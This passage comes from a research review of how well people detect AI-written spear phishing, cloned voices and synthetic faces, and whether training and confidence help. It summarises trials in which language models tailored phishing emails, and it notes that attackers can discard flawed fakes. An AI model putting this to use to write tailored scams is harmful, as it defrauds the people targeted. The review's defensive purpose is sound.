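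The effect is smaller in an ordinary inbox. If 10 of every 1,000 messages are phishing, the old rule lowers the chance that a clean email is phishing from 1% to 0.4%, and hardly anyone would act on the difference. The old rule matters most when something else, such as a request for money, has already made the reader doubt a message. If she is undecided about ringing the sender, she may decide not to because the message is well written.

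### Why experience does not correct the rule

Even people who read email all day may not notice and adjust when the cue fails. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) argue that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict what happens and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn those regularities. They also warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is valid.

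Firefighters can usually learn from experience because fires behave in fairly consistent ways and firefighters soon see whether a guess was right. Phishing messages also followed consistent patterns for a while, but attackers can change them once people learn to recognise them. People also get little feedback on their judgements about phishing, so someone with ten years of experience may still rely on patterns from ten years ago without knowing that they no longer hold.

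Genuine work emails are much more regular than phishing emails. An employee knows which system sends her payslips, how her director signs off and whether the IT department ever asks for passwords. Her intuition about what normally happens at work may therefore be good even when her idea of what phishing looks like is out of date.

### Trials that sent AI-written messages

Czybik and colleagues ran the most informative field trial, because they compared generic and tailored emails and had both people and models write each kind. Generic emails did about equally well whoever wrote them. 4.1% of recipients clicked on a human-written email about a password reset, and 3.7% clicked on a model-written one about a staff survey. The click rate was 10.0% for emails tailored by models and 24.2% for emails tailored by a senior researcher, though only 99 people received a hand-tailored email.

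The near tripling of the click rate overstates the effect of tailoring, because only people with information about them online could receive a tailored email, while most generic emails went to people without any. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. About 6% of them clicked overall, with rates from 3.3% to 7.6% depending on the email and on how much information was available. Among comparable people, tailoring raised clicks by a factor of somewhat less than two.

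Tailored emails were less effective against people with the most public information. About 6% of them clicked, hardly more than the share who clicked on a generic email, compared with about 12% of people with a small or moderate amount of public information. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles and drifted away from them, which made the emails less specific. People with long profiles clicked on generic emails about as often as the others, so the lower rate is more likely due to weaker emails than to more careful readers. The trial used fairly small models that can run on an attacker's own computer, so an attacker with a better model might not have this problem.

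Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, tested stronger models from 2024 on 101 people recruited around universities, who expected marketing emails. The click rate was 12% for a control email, 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for automated emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited.

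The match between AI and experts is less exact than it looks. Each group had about 25 people, so the true click rate for full automation could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. The experts wrote one email about a research collaboration for their whole group, whereas the AI wrote a different one for each person. A formatting fault changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who got a faulty email clicked, compared with about 38% of the rest. These numbers are too small to show that the fault increased clicks, but it evidently did not deter many people.

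The control email was real spam that the researchers had toned down until email programs stopped blocking it. The gap between 12% and 54% therefore reflects a better story, better writing and more personal detail combined. The click rates are much higher than in Czybik and colleagues' trial, probably in part because these participants had signed up to receive emails, while the university staff in that trial had received phishing training and knew that an exercise was coming.

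AI seems to have caught up with human experts quickly. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) reported an earlier trial with 112 participants, in which up to 44% clicked on emails by GPT-4, compared with up to 79% for emails that people wrote using psychological techniques. Heiding and colleagues graded the AI emails from both years and would have changed nothing in 71% of the 2024 emails, up from 25% a year earlier. Most of the remaining corrections were to single words or phrases.

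*Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024) reports a larger trial of phishing that imitates an organisation's internal mail. The trial covered about 9,000 employees of a public university over 11 months and found that model-written emails could match those written by people.

### The Brigham Young University reports

In September 2026, news outlets reported that AI had become better than people at writing scams. According to KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, a BYU study found that AI-generated messages fooled people 28% of the time, compared with 21% for human-written ones, and that AI matched or outperformed humans in 80% of cases. Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) reports that the study began about three years earlier and used GPT-4.

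The figures come from Francia, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*. They gave 25 people 12 text messages each, printed on paper. Cybersecurity and honours students had written half of the messages and GPT-4 the other half, using the same personal details. Participants ranked the messages from most to least convincing and marked the point above which they would click. They only said which messages they would click, so "fooled" overstates the result.

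The difference between 28% and 21% was not statistically significant (p = .18). The odds of clicking on an AI message could have been anywhere from 15% lower to 145% higher. The 80% figure, which is not a share of cases, seems to come from a statistical model that estimated an 80.3% probability that AI messages were better by any margin. In the same model, the probability that AI raised the odds of a click by more than half was only 20%.

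Participants guessed correctly whether a person or GPT-4 had written a message 52% of the time, about the same as chance. The subject of a message had more effect than its author on whether they said they would click. They said they would click on 38% of the messages about their jobs, compared with 19% about their hobbies and 17% about their social media posts.

KSL also reported that people were 2.3 times as likely to click on a message that mentioned a coworker. That figure probably comes from *Engineered Persuasion*, a second study from the same university, which found an odds ratio of 2.29 between its most and least personal messages. But an odds ratio overstates the increase in likelihood when the event is common. The share of responses in which people said they would open the link rose from 31.9% for the least personal messages to 43.0% for the most personal, a factor of about 1.3.

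### Fluency or tailoring

*Engineered Persuasion* comes closest to testing the effect of tailoring alone, because GPT-4o wrote every email and only the amount of personal information varied. Each of 180 US workers rated eight emails that drew on details they had supplied.

| Information the model had | Would open the link |
|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 36.4% |
| Also job duties | 36.3% |
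| Also a coworker and a shared project | 43.0% |

Only the highest level of personal detail had a clearly higher result than the lowest. Since all the emails were equally fluent, fluency can't explain the rise. Among participants who would not open the link, the share who would report the email also fell, from 37% at the lowest level to 28% at the highest, while the share who would delete it rose from 14% to 20%. All the participants knew the emails were fake, however, so the study measured how convincing the emails seemed, not whether people would have caught them.

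The evidence against fluency as a cause is weaker than it first appears. Czybik and colleagues found no advantage for model-written generic emails, and Francia and colleagues found no significant advantage for GPT-4's text messages, but the human-written messages in these studies were also competent. None of the trials compared clean text with the same text full of mistakes. They show that a model can write about as well as a capable person, but not how much it helps an attacker who writes badly or doesn't know the recipient's language.

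In *Phish Out of Water*, a study by NIST and Walmart, Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested 26 cues of five types in simulated phishing emails sent to more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 7.2% clicked. Preliminary results from a follow-up survey of nearly 3,000 employees suggest that clicking did not differ between types of cue. If that holds, a spelling error put people off no more than a wrong logo or a strange link did. This doesn't show that cues are useless, because the study compared types of cue, not emails with and without them. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) found that the click rate rose from 7.0% to 15.0% as emails got harder. But the NIST scale they used counts an email as harder both when it has fewer cues and when its story fits the recipient's work, so missing cues may not explain the whole rise.

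Tailoring is thus the better-supported cause of the extra clicks, and people are still good at it. AI mainly changes how much labour it takes. Czybik and colleagues' researcher spent nearly 12 hours on 100 emails and got 24 clicks, about two per hour of skilled work. Their software took about 45 seconds per email on a single graphics processor, or about eight clicks per hour of processing. It ran unattended and could have run on many processors at once.

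### Cues that fail, survive or mislead

AI removes some cues and leaves others alone. It also turns some features that people used to trust into an advantage for the attacker.

| Feature of the message | Effect of AI writing | How people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling, grammar and phrasing | Removed | Participants in Heiding and colleagues' trial trusted the presentation of AI and expert emails equally |
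| Sender's address | Left | The commonest reason for suspicion in the same trial |
| Link destination | Left | 16 of Francia and colleagues' 25 participants mentioned it |
| Unexpected or risky request | Left | 76% of comments on it in *Engineered Persuasion* counted against the message |
| Unusual channel | Left | 58 of 62 comments in *Engineered Persuasion* counted against the message |
| Correct personal detail | Turned against the reader | 67% of comments in *Engineered Persuasion* counted in the message's favour |

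Urgency is hard to place in the table because comments about it in *Engineered Persuasion* were split almost evenly, with some people treating a deadline as a sign of importance and others as a sign of fraud. Attackers may not need urgency anyway. Nineteen people who had clicked in Czybik and colleagues' trial answered a questionnaire, and those who had received tailored emails reported very little pressure to click.

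Personal detail is the most dangerous cue to keep trusting. Suppose that 70% of genuine work emails and 5% of phishing emails once mentioned something specific about the recipient's work. A correct detail would have lowered the probability of phishing from 50% to about 7%. If AI puts such details into 70% of phishing emails, a detail is no longer evidence and the probability stays at 50%. A reader who still trusts the detail as before would be about 93% sure that the message is genuine, whereas clean spelling would have made her only 70% sure.

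Personal detail in an email from a stranger may even be a sign of phishing. If 70% of phishing emails from unknown senders mention the recipient's current project, but only 20% of genuine first emails from strangers do, that detail should raise the probability of phishing from 50% to about 78%. In Heiding and colleagues' trial, about 40% of the people who answered in the AI groups gave personal detail as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group.

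Wrong details can also give an attacker away. One worker in *Engineered Persuasion* noticed that an email referred to lesson plans they had never written, and another's email mentioned a team they didn't have. Such mistakes help when they occur, but they are unreliable warning signs. Heiding and colleagues' software built accurate and sufficient profiles of 88% of its targets and profiled the wrong person in only 4% of cases.

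However well written the message, the attacker still has to send it from somewhere, lead the reader somewhere and ask for something of value, and the surviving cues come from these steps. Heiding and colleagues showed that the sender's details were still informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated all 51 of the trial's AI-generated emails as suspicious and, when asked why, often cited the sender. Over half of the people who had received those emails clicked, but they were just reading their mail, while the model had been asked about suspicion. Claude also flagged none of 18 genuine emails, though with so few, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the same 51 AI-generated emails.

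People often misread the cues that remain. Two of Francia and colleagues' participants were more willing to click on a link that began with "https", which shows only that the connection is encrypted, and one trusted an address because it ended in ".edu". When an attacker has taken over a colleague's account, the sender's address is genuine, so checking it doesn't help. The request is still unusual, which is one reason to base checks on what a message asks for rather than how it looks.

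### Making genuine mail more predictable

An attacker controls how often a feature appears in phishing, but an employer has some control over how often it appears in genuine mail. Suppose 50% of phishing emails and 5% of genuine ones ask the recipient to log in through a link. In an inbox where 10 of every 1,000 messages are phishing, an email with this request has about a 9% chance of being phishing. If the employer stops sending most of these links, so that they appear in 0.5% of genuine emails, the chance rises to about 50%. Better writing doesn't help the attacker here. The attacker could ask for something else, but only a limited number of requests are worth making, and an organisation can set a rule for each.

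Some people already reason this way. Ten of Francia and colleagues' participants commented on the use of text messages, nearly all with suspicion, and one said that the employer had warned staff that valid messages would come by email. A rule like that meets Kahneman and Klein's first condition because it creates a regularity that people can learn. Staff can also apply it without judging the writing, but it depends on managers following it. If a finance director sends one urgent payment request by text, staff learn that real requests sometimes arrive that way.

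Czybik and colleagues recommend adding tailored attacks to awareness training. This makes sense if it teaches people that a message can mention their name and project and still be fake. It would do harm if they learned a new list of signs of AI writing instead. People can't reliably recognise AI text, and even if they could, they would learn little about whether the sender was honest, because many honest colleagues also use chatbots to write their emails.

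### Confidence when the old cues are gone

*Engineered Persuasion* also asked participants how confident they were that they could identify phishing, which is close to a one-question measure of detection self-efficacy. Before seeing the emails, 48% said they were very confident and 45% somewhat confident. Their confidence did not significantly predict how convincing they found the emails or whether they would open the links, and it did not change the effect of personal detail.

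This is weak support for the prediction that detection self-efficacy no longer correlates with good judgement once fakes contain few usable cues, because 93% of participants gave one of two answers, leaving little variation to analyse. The study also included no genuine emails, so it could not measure participants' sensitivity. Nearly everyone felt capable, yet participants said they would open the link over a third of the time, even though they knew that every message was phishing.

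## Whether people can learn to spot cloned voices and faces

A clerk who hears her director on the phone decides that the voice is his and assumes that a person is speaking. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested these two judgements on separate groups of listeners and got quite different results. They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 Americans from each speaker's recorded answers to just two prompts.

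### Whose voice it is, and whether it is real

In the identity task, 304 people heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some clips were synthetic. When both clips were real and came from one speaker, the median listener said "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, the median listener said "same" 83% of the time. The median listener said "same" for 11% of pairs from two real people with similar voices, so listeners weren't just answering "same" to everything.

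In the naturalness task, 300 other people heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7. A fifth of them did no better than chance on the clones.

When listeners had to say whether a voice was real, they took about 39% of the clones for real people. The 80% result comes from listeners who had to say whose voice it was, so it doesn't mean that cloned voices fool people 80% of the time.

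The identity task is the better model of phone fraud, because the clerk isn't wondering whether her director's voice is AI-generated. But the speakers were strangers to the listeners, so the study can't show whether a longtime colleague of the director would do better. The clips were also short, averaging about five seconds.

Listeners most often said they had relied on cues such as inflection, accent, breathing and background noise. They mentioned background noise 79 times, but Barrington and colleagues found no sign that it affected performance. Longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge, so the researchers suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. The drawback for the clerk is that this keeps her on the line with the fraudster.

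### Newer voices, and more doubt about real ones

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) covers many more systems, with fakes from 138 voice generators. Its 1,768 participants made 35,532 judgements of speech, and it compares their accuracy with that of 472 people in a 2021 study. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The ability to tell the two apart (d′) fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, and the response criterion moved from 0 to about −0.1, which means people became readier to call any recording fake. That is partly why they still catch nearly as many fakes. Some of the difference may come from the two studies using different recordings.

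The averages combine generators with widely different detection rates. Listeners caught 75% to 77% of fakes from the easiest types, mostly older designs, but only 61% to 66% of fakes from commercial services and systems that work like language models. Barrington and colleagues' 60.8% for ElevenLabs is close to the bottom of that range.

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark any part of a recording that they suspected was synthetic. The listeners did worse than chance at detecting fully synthetic speech. But they rated real and synthetic speech differently on how mechanical, expressive or clear it sounded. They seem to have heard a difference without recognising it as a sign of a fake.

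Most other results for voices show 60% to 80% accuracy, according to the review in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 56 studies, which concluded that people detect deepfakes inconsistently and often too poorly to rely on. It also points out that most studies of voices use short, neutral sentences with no context. Fraudulent calls have plenty of context, which the fraudster chooses.

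### Faces and video

Most research on faces uses StyleGAN, a family of programs that generate portraits of people who don't exist. In the studies *Is this real?* reviews, people's accuracy ranged from chance to about 65% on such faces and from 58% to 89% on video. The video range is wide partly because some fakes were much cruder than others.

People can do worse than chance on faces. Miller, Steward and colleagues, in *AI Hyperrealism*, found that people judged AI-generated white faces to be human more often than real ones. The generators were trained mostly on photographs of white people, so they produce white faces best. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, used faces from the later StyleGAN3, and ordinary adults identified only about 31% of the fakes. Their d′ was −0.49, so they were more likely to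 call a real face fake than a synthetic one.

An invented face is useful for a fake profile but not for impersonating someone's director. The more relevant result for impersonation comes from *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, which tested ChatGPT-generated images of celebrities. Knowing a face well may therefore give little protection, at least in still pictures.

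Skill at spotting one kind of fake doesn't imply skill at spotting another. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested the same people on faces and voices. Participants performed above chance on each, but the two abilities were separate. Someone who knows she is good at spotting fake profile pictures therefore knows little about how well she would spot a cloned voice on the phone.

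### What people believed about their own ability

Miller and colleagues found that the people who made the most errors were the most confident. In *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, Dolan (2026) describes a later study in which confidence corresponded to accuracy among super-recognisers, people with exceptional memory for faces, but not among ordinary participants.

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested about 1,100 Americans on real and AI-generated images, then asked how confident they were that they could tell the two apart. Confidence correlated .12 with accuracy on the fakes and .16 with accuracy on the real images, so it accounted for less than 3% of the variation in either. Both correlations are weaker than the .27 that Wang and colleagues found for phishing emails.

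There is less evidence on voices. Barrington and colleagues didn't ask listeners how sure they were. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, people who gave themselves the top rating for computer skills were about 4 percentage points more accurate than everyone else. The studies reviewed in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* found no advantage for people with a computing education. Either way, people's confidence in their technical skills is a poor guide to whether they would recognise a clone.

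### Teaching people to look for flaws

Training usually shows people the mistakes that generators make. In about five minutes, Gray and colleagues pointed out flaws in six synthetic faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, gave people ten practice faces with feedback, and showed the flaws again. Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, taught people to inspect a face region by region and look for flaws like glasses that merge into the skin. Chen, Seo and colleagues, in *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, gave 237 people two short sessions on flaws, on how generators combine features of real faces, or on both. Geissler and colleagues compared five short lessons, and the most effective was a list of common errors with an example image for each.

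The table shows sensitivity and criterion with and without training. Gray and colleagues report these measures, but the other rows are estimates based on average hit and false-alarm rates.

| Training | d′ without | d′ with | c without | c with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary adults | −0.49 | −0.07 | +0.34 | 0.00 |
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | 0.02 | 0.74 | +0.32 | −0.02 |
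| Chen, Seo and colleagues, after one session | 0.41 | 0.79 | +0.15 | −0.16 |
| Geissler and colleagues, errors with examples | 1.28 | 1.49 | +0.35 | +0.09 |
| Rehman and colleagues | 0.94 | 1.15 | +0.30 | −0.24 |

Every course improved sensitivity but also made people more suspicious. In Rehman and colleagues' trial, increased suspicion accounts for most of the change. Trained participants went from catching 57% of synthetic faces to 79%, but their accuracy on real faces fell from 78% to 63%. Overall they were right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for a control group that had a coffee break instead, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = .08).

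Gray and colleagues' course removed ordinary adults' tendency to prefer fake faces but didn't teach them to tell fake from real. The clearest evidence comes from a second test, in which people saw a real and a synthetic face side by side and picked the fake, so being more suspicious couldn't affect their scores. Ordinary adults picked correctly 42% of the time without training and 48% with it, still slightly below chance. Super-recognisers went from 54% to 64%.

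A second lesson on flaws can make people worse at recognising real faces. In Chen, Seo and colleagues' study, accuracy on real faces fell from 59% to 54% after the second lesson. The decline was steepest among those who had started out best, whose accuracy fell from 76% before any training to 62% after one session and 54% after two. Any group chosen for a high first score is likely to score somewhat lower later, but similar people in the other two conditions kept accuracy of about 70%. The flaw lessons showed only synthetic faces, while the other lessons also showed real ones, and the researchers think this biased people towards calling faces synthetic.

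Chen, Seo and colleagues also asked participants to rate their confidence in each judgement from 50% to 100%. Average confidence rose from about 79% before training to 83% after two sessions, while accuracy rose from 58% to 63%, so participants were about 20 points overconfident both before and after. The gap widened for real faces, because accuracy dropped by 7 points and confidence stayed at 80%.

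One of the lessons that failed in Geissler and colleagues' experiment had people judge ten images with immediate feedback but no explanation of what to look for. This group reported confidence of 74 out of 100, against 68 in the control group, but was no more accurate on fakes or on real images. The difference in confidence narrowly missed significance (p = .09), so it may be chance. If it is real, the practice made people more confident without making them more accurate.

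### Teaching people to use their impressions

Dawel, George and colleagues, in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, report much larger gains from a different method. Synthetic faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive. People notice these qualities but interpret them backwards, mistaking odd-looking faces for fakes. In about an hour of training, 45 people rated about 100 faces on the six qualities and were told which faces were synthetic, but not how the qualities differed between real and synthetic faces.

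In a test with new faces, participants saw two real faces and one synthetic one and had to pick the synthetic one. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 80% with training, where guessing would give 33%, and all 45 participants improved. Their confidence was well calibrated only after training, which is the best evidence in this area that training can bring belief into line with skill. A control group that took the test twice without training ruled out practice as the explanation. A Canadian team got similar results online, and UVic's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* reports a gain of nearly 30 per cent in under an hour for that study.

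Being more suspicious of faces in general can't raise someone's score on a test that asks which of three faces is fake, so the improvement must come from getting better at telling fake faces from real ones. The test is also easier than real life, where people aren't told that exactly one of three faces is fake.

A second programme, DISCERN-AI, combines written instructions with practice. University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a session of 15 to 20 minutes that covers three kinds of feature in turn: those that mislead people, such as familiarity; useful ones that people overlook, such as a very polished image; and those to ignore, such as smooth skin and smiling. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four preregistered experiments with 661 people, in which participants scored below chance without the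 training and above chance after it. The university says hits rose and false alarms fell. A computer model trained on the same features reached 94%, so the features contain more information than the trainees used.

Training can also make people less suspicious of genuine material. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* reports a trial in which the accuracy of 32 analysts rose 9 percentage points from 72%. Most of the gain came from real images, on which they improved by 14 points. With so few analysts, the true gain on real images could be from 1 to 28 points, but the effect is in the opposite direction to Rehman and colleagues' result.

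Voices and video have no equivalent of these trials. Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, let some listeners hear labelled examples of fake speech beforehand. Those listeners had a 75.5% chance of finding a random fake more suspicious than a random genuine clip, compared with 73.8% for listeners who heard no examples. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that teaching listeners specific cues can produce modest gains. Listeners in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* got better at catching fakes over successive rounds. For video, Geissler and colleagues cite research in which literacy tips made deepfakes less credible to viewers, but the viewers could simply have become more suspicious of all videos.

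### How long the gains last

Two research groups tested people again after a delay, and their results differ. Geissler and colleagues invited everyone back after two weeks. The group that had seen errors with examples caught 68% of the fakes, down from 74% straight after the lesson. The control group caught 64%, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. The trained group's advantage in d′ shrank from about 0.2 to less than 0.1. About a third of the participants didn't return, so the follow-up could easily have missed a small lasting benefit.

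In the DISCERN-AI experiments, people who took a shortened version of the training still scored above chance 20 days later, on a second test they didn't expect. The difference may come from the method, since DISCERN-AI corrected a consistent misreading, while Geissler and colleagues asked people to remember a list. It may also come from the images, because all of DISCERN-AI's fakes were faces from a single generator.

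Gray and colleagues did no follow-up. Dawel, Mah and colleagues say in *People can learn to spot AI faces* that they don't yet know whether the effects of their training last. The longest delay between training and testing in any of these trials is 20 days, which is short for a skill that an employee might need once in two years.

### When the sign disappears

A generator's mistakes come from how it works, and its developers try to fix them. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* notes that a software update or a different prompt can remove them. Gray and colleagues found StyleGAN3 faces harder to detect than StyleGAN2 faces had been in earlier studies, and super-recognisers scored above chance on the older generator but at chance on the newer one. Gray and colleagues expect training on flaws to help less as the flaws become less obvious.

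Even without a newer generator, an attacker can make fakes harder to detect by discarding the flawed ones. Chen, Seo and colleagues made a similar selection for their experiment. They generated 5,000 StyleGAN3 faces, of which at least two of three researchers rated 510 as high quality. The study also shows the effect of selection, since its StyleGAN2 faces came from a set without obvious flaws and were harder to detect than those from the newer StyleGAN3. After one training session on StyleGAN3 faces, participants caught about 84% of the StyleGAN3 fakes but wrongly flagged 41% of real faces. The training carried over to StyleGAN2 faces, raising detection from about 36% to 59%, but participants were still poor at spotting them.

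Success at spotting fakes from one generator can give people a false idea of their ability. Before training, participants in Rehman and colleagues' study caught about 89% of the fakes from one image tool and 25% of those from another, so someone who had seen only the first tool's fakes could easily overrate their skill.

The qualities that Dawel and colleagues teach people to look for may last longer than flaws, because they come from how generators learn. A program trained on millions of faces tends to produce typical ones. But Dawel's team warns that the clues may shift with other models, and ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) says the researchers still have to test whether the training works on other kinds of AI faces. The training also seems unlikely to help much against impersonation. A good fake of the director copies his crooked nose,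 so it should look no more average than he does.

Suppose that the clerk takes a five-minute course on teeth and hairlines and gets eight of the ten practice faces right. This mastery experience gives her some reason to believe that she can detect fakes. A year later she joins a video call with someone who looks like her director, checks his teeth and hairline, and finds nothing wrong. The absence of these flaws is no longer evidence that he is real, just as clean spelling is no longer evidence that an email is genuine, but it reassures her more than it would an untrained colleague. If she then approves the payment without ringing him, the course has made her easier to deceive. Nobody tells her when generators stop making the mistakes she learned, so her belief can outlast the skill that justified it. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) makes a similar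 point about people with no training, whose visual rules date from earlier, less sophisticated generators.

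## Controlled trials of anti-phishing training

In some of the face-spotting trials, confidence and accuracy rose together, but that doesn't show that confidence improved accuracy. If anti-phishing training works through self-efficacy, training should raise it, people with more of it should behave more safely, and the rise should be large enough to account for the improvement in behaviour. Testing this requires a trial that measures self-efficacy and behaviour in both trained and untrained people.

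### Discussion, role-play and reporting

*The Effects of Group Discussion and Role-playing Training on Self-efficacy, Support-seeking* (Chen, Sacre and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled trial with 105 employees of a European university, in three groups of 35. Two groups attended an 85-minute workshop that opened with a short tutorial on phishing. In the discussion workshop, people examined two real phishing emails that had targeted the university, then talked in small groups about messages they had received and how they had responded. In the role-playing workshop, teams of two to four played hackers. Each team wrote a phishing email, sent it to another team along with two genuine messages, and tried to pick out the fake among the three it received. The control group only answered questionnaires.

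Everyone rated their self-efficacy before the workshops and a week later, and the workshop groups also rated it within a day of the training. The ratings covered recognising suspicious emails and keeping up with phishing techniques, so they mostly measured detection self-efficacy. Between 20 and 50 days after the first questionnaire, the IT team sent everyone three simulated phishing emails about a week apart. All participants knew that three tests were coming and how to report a suspicious email.

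Self-efficacy rose in both trained groups. The discussion group rated themselves significantly higher straight after the workshop and a week later. The role-playing group's rise was significant only after a week, though the two p-values were close (.064 straight after and .046 a week later). But Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the one-week changes in all three groups (p = .145). This comparison matters more, because people may rate themselves higher the second time they answer the same questions, even without training.

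Chen and colleagues suggest that many employees rated themselves too highly at the start to go much higher. This can explain only part of the result, because the average starting score was 36 on a scale from 7 to 49, which left room for a rise of 1.7 standard deviations. The small groups are probably the bigger problem. With two groups of 35, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about two thirds of a standard deviation, or roughly 5 points here. The trial could easily have missed a real gain of 3 points.

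The phishing tests gave a clearer result for reports than for clicks.

| Group of 35 | Clicks, all three tests | Reports, first test | Reports, second test | Reports, third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Discussion | 3 | 10 | 18 | 19 |
| Role-playing | 4 | 4 | 23 | 20 |

Each trained group made 47 reports out of a possible 105, compared with 18 in the control group. Clicks were about equally rare in all three groups. The trial had almost no chance of finding an effect on clicking because there were only ten clicks on 315 emails. Even if one of the workshops had prevented every click, a difference of zero clicks against three would not have been statistically significant (p ≈ .25).

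Self-efficacy a week after training did not significantly predict clicks or reports. Its link with reports was positive but weak (p = .08). Each extra point of self-efficacy went with about 0.03 more reports out of three. Workshop participants averaged 39.9 points straight after training, about 3.6 points above the whole sample's average of 36.3 beforehand. If training caused all of that rise and the link with reporting were causal, the rise would produce about 0.1 extra reports per person. The trained groups made 0.83 more reports per person than the control group, so self-efficacy would explain roughly an eighth of the gap, or just over a quarter at the top of the plausible range for the link.

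### What else could have raised reporting

The workshops may have made people more willing to ask for help. Chen and colleagues also measured how inclined people were to do this when they received a suspicious email, and the role-playing group gained significantly more than the control group (p = .026). But this measure did not predict reports either. Participants also had to imagine an email they already found suspicious, and a good fake may not seem suspicious.

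The way the trial formed its groups may also have affected the results. Staff signed up for time slots, and Chen and colleagues randomly assigned slots with eight or more people to one of the two workshops and put all smaller slots in the control group. The three groups had a similar mix of ages, genders and faculties. But before any training, 13 people in the discussion group and 11 in the role-playing group mentioned blocking or reporting suspicious emails, compared with 6 in the control group. That difference could be chance, but it favours the groups that later reported more. Workshop participants had also met the researchers in person and received €25, compared with €10 for the control group, so they may have felt more obliged to cooperate.

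About a dozen of the 70 workshop participants rated their self-efficacy lower after training. One had found that a phishing email was easier to write than expected and hard to tell from genuine mail. Three others had started with quite high ratings. Some of these drops are probably due to chance, but some participants may have become better calibrated. An employer who judged the workshop by whether it raised self-efficacy would count these people as failures.

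Other trials suggest that behaviour can improve without better detection. *Training to Mitigate Phishing Attacks Using Mindfulness Techniques* (2017), as summarised in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), compared extra training in rules for spotting phishing with mindfulness training, which teaches people to pause and think about a request before acting on it. When a simulated attack asked for university passwords ten days later, people with the mindfulness training were less likely to fall for it than those who had learned rules or had no training. However, Chen and colleagues cite an online experiment by Hull and colleagues in which story-based training led to higher self-efficacy and more accurate detection than mindfulness training. The two results needn't conflict, since pausing may help people withhold a password without helping them judge an email.

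### Misinformation games and the missing genuine items

Chen and colleagues counted reports of fake emails but not of genuine ones, so their workshops may have taught people to recognise phishing or just to report more emails of every kind. Research on misinformation games shows how much this omission can matter. In the online game *Bad News*, players build a fake-news empire and learn six common techniques, including impersonation and emotional language. The designers call this inoculation because a weak dose of manipulation is meant to build resistance to stronger ones. The role-playing workshop used a similar principle.

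In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) randomly assigned 196 people to play either the game *Bad News* or Tetris for 15 minutes. Before and after playing, participants rated on seven-point scales how reliable 18 invented false posts were and how confident they felt in each rating. Reliability ratings fell by 0.45 points among *Bad News* players and 0.09 among Tetris players. Confidence rose by 0.22 points among *Bad News* players and fell by 0.06 among Tetris players, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

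Basol and colleagues stress that confidence rose only among the 71% of players whose ratings moved in the right direction. But every post in the analysis was false, so lower ratings always counted as improvement, even from a player who had become suspicious of everything. The result therefore doesn't show that the added confidence was well founded.

Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, repeated the experiment with 353 students and included more true posts. Four student teams each ran their own version, with 24 false posts and 8 true ones. As in the original experiment, playing the game reduced belief in false posts, by 0.58 standard deviations, but it also reduced belief in true posts, by 0.51. Players became no better at telling the two apart, and a statistical comparison favoured no effect over some effect by about eight to one. One team found a slightly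 larger drop for false posts than for true ones (p = .04).

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) had reached the same conclusion in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination* by reanalysing earlier studies of such games. Like d′, their measure is not affected by a general tendency to disbelieve. They warn that the games may be counterproductive.

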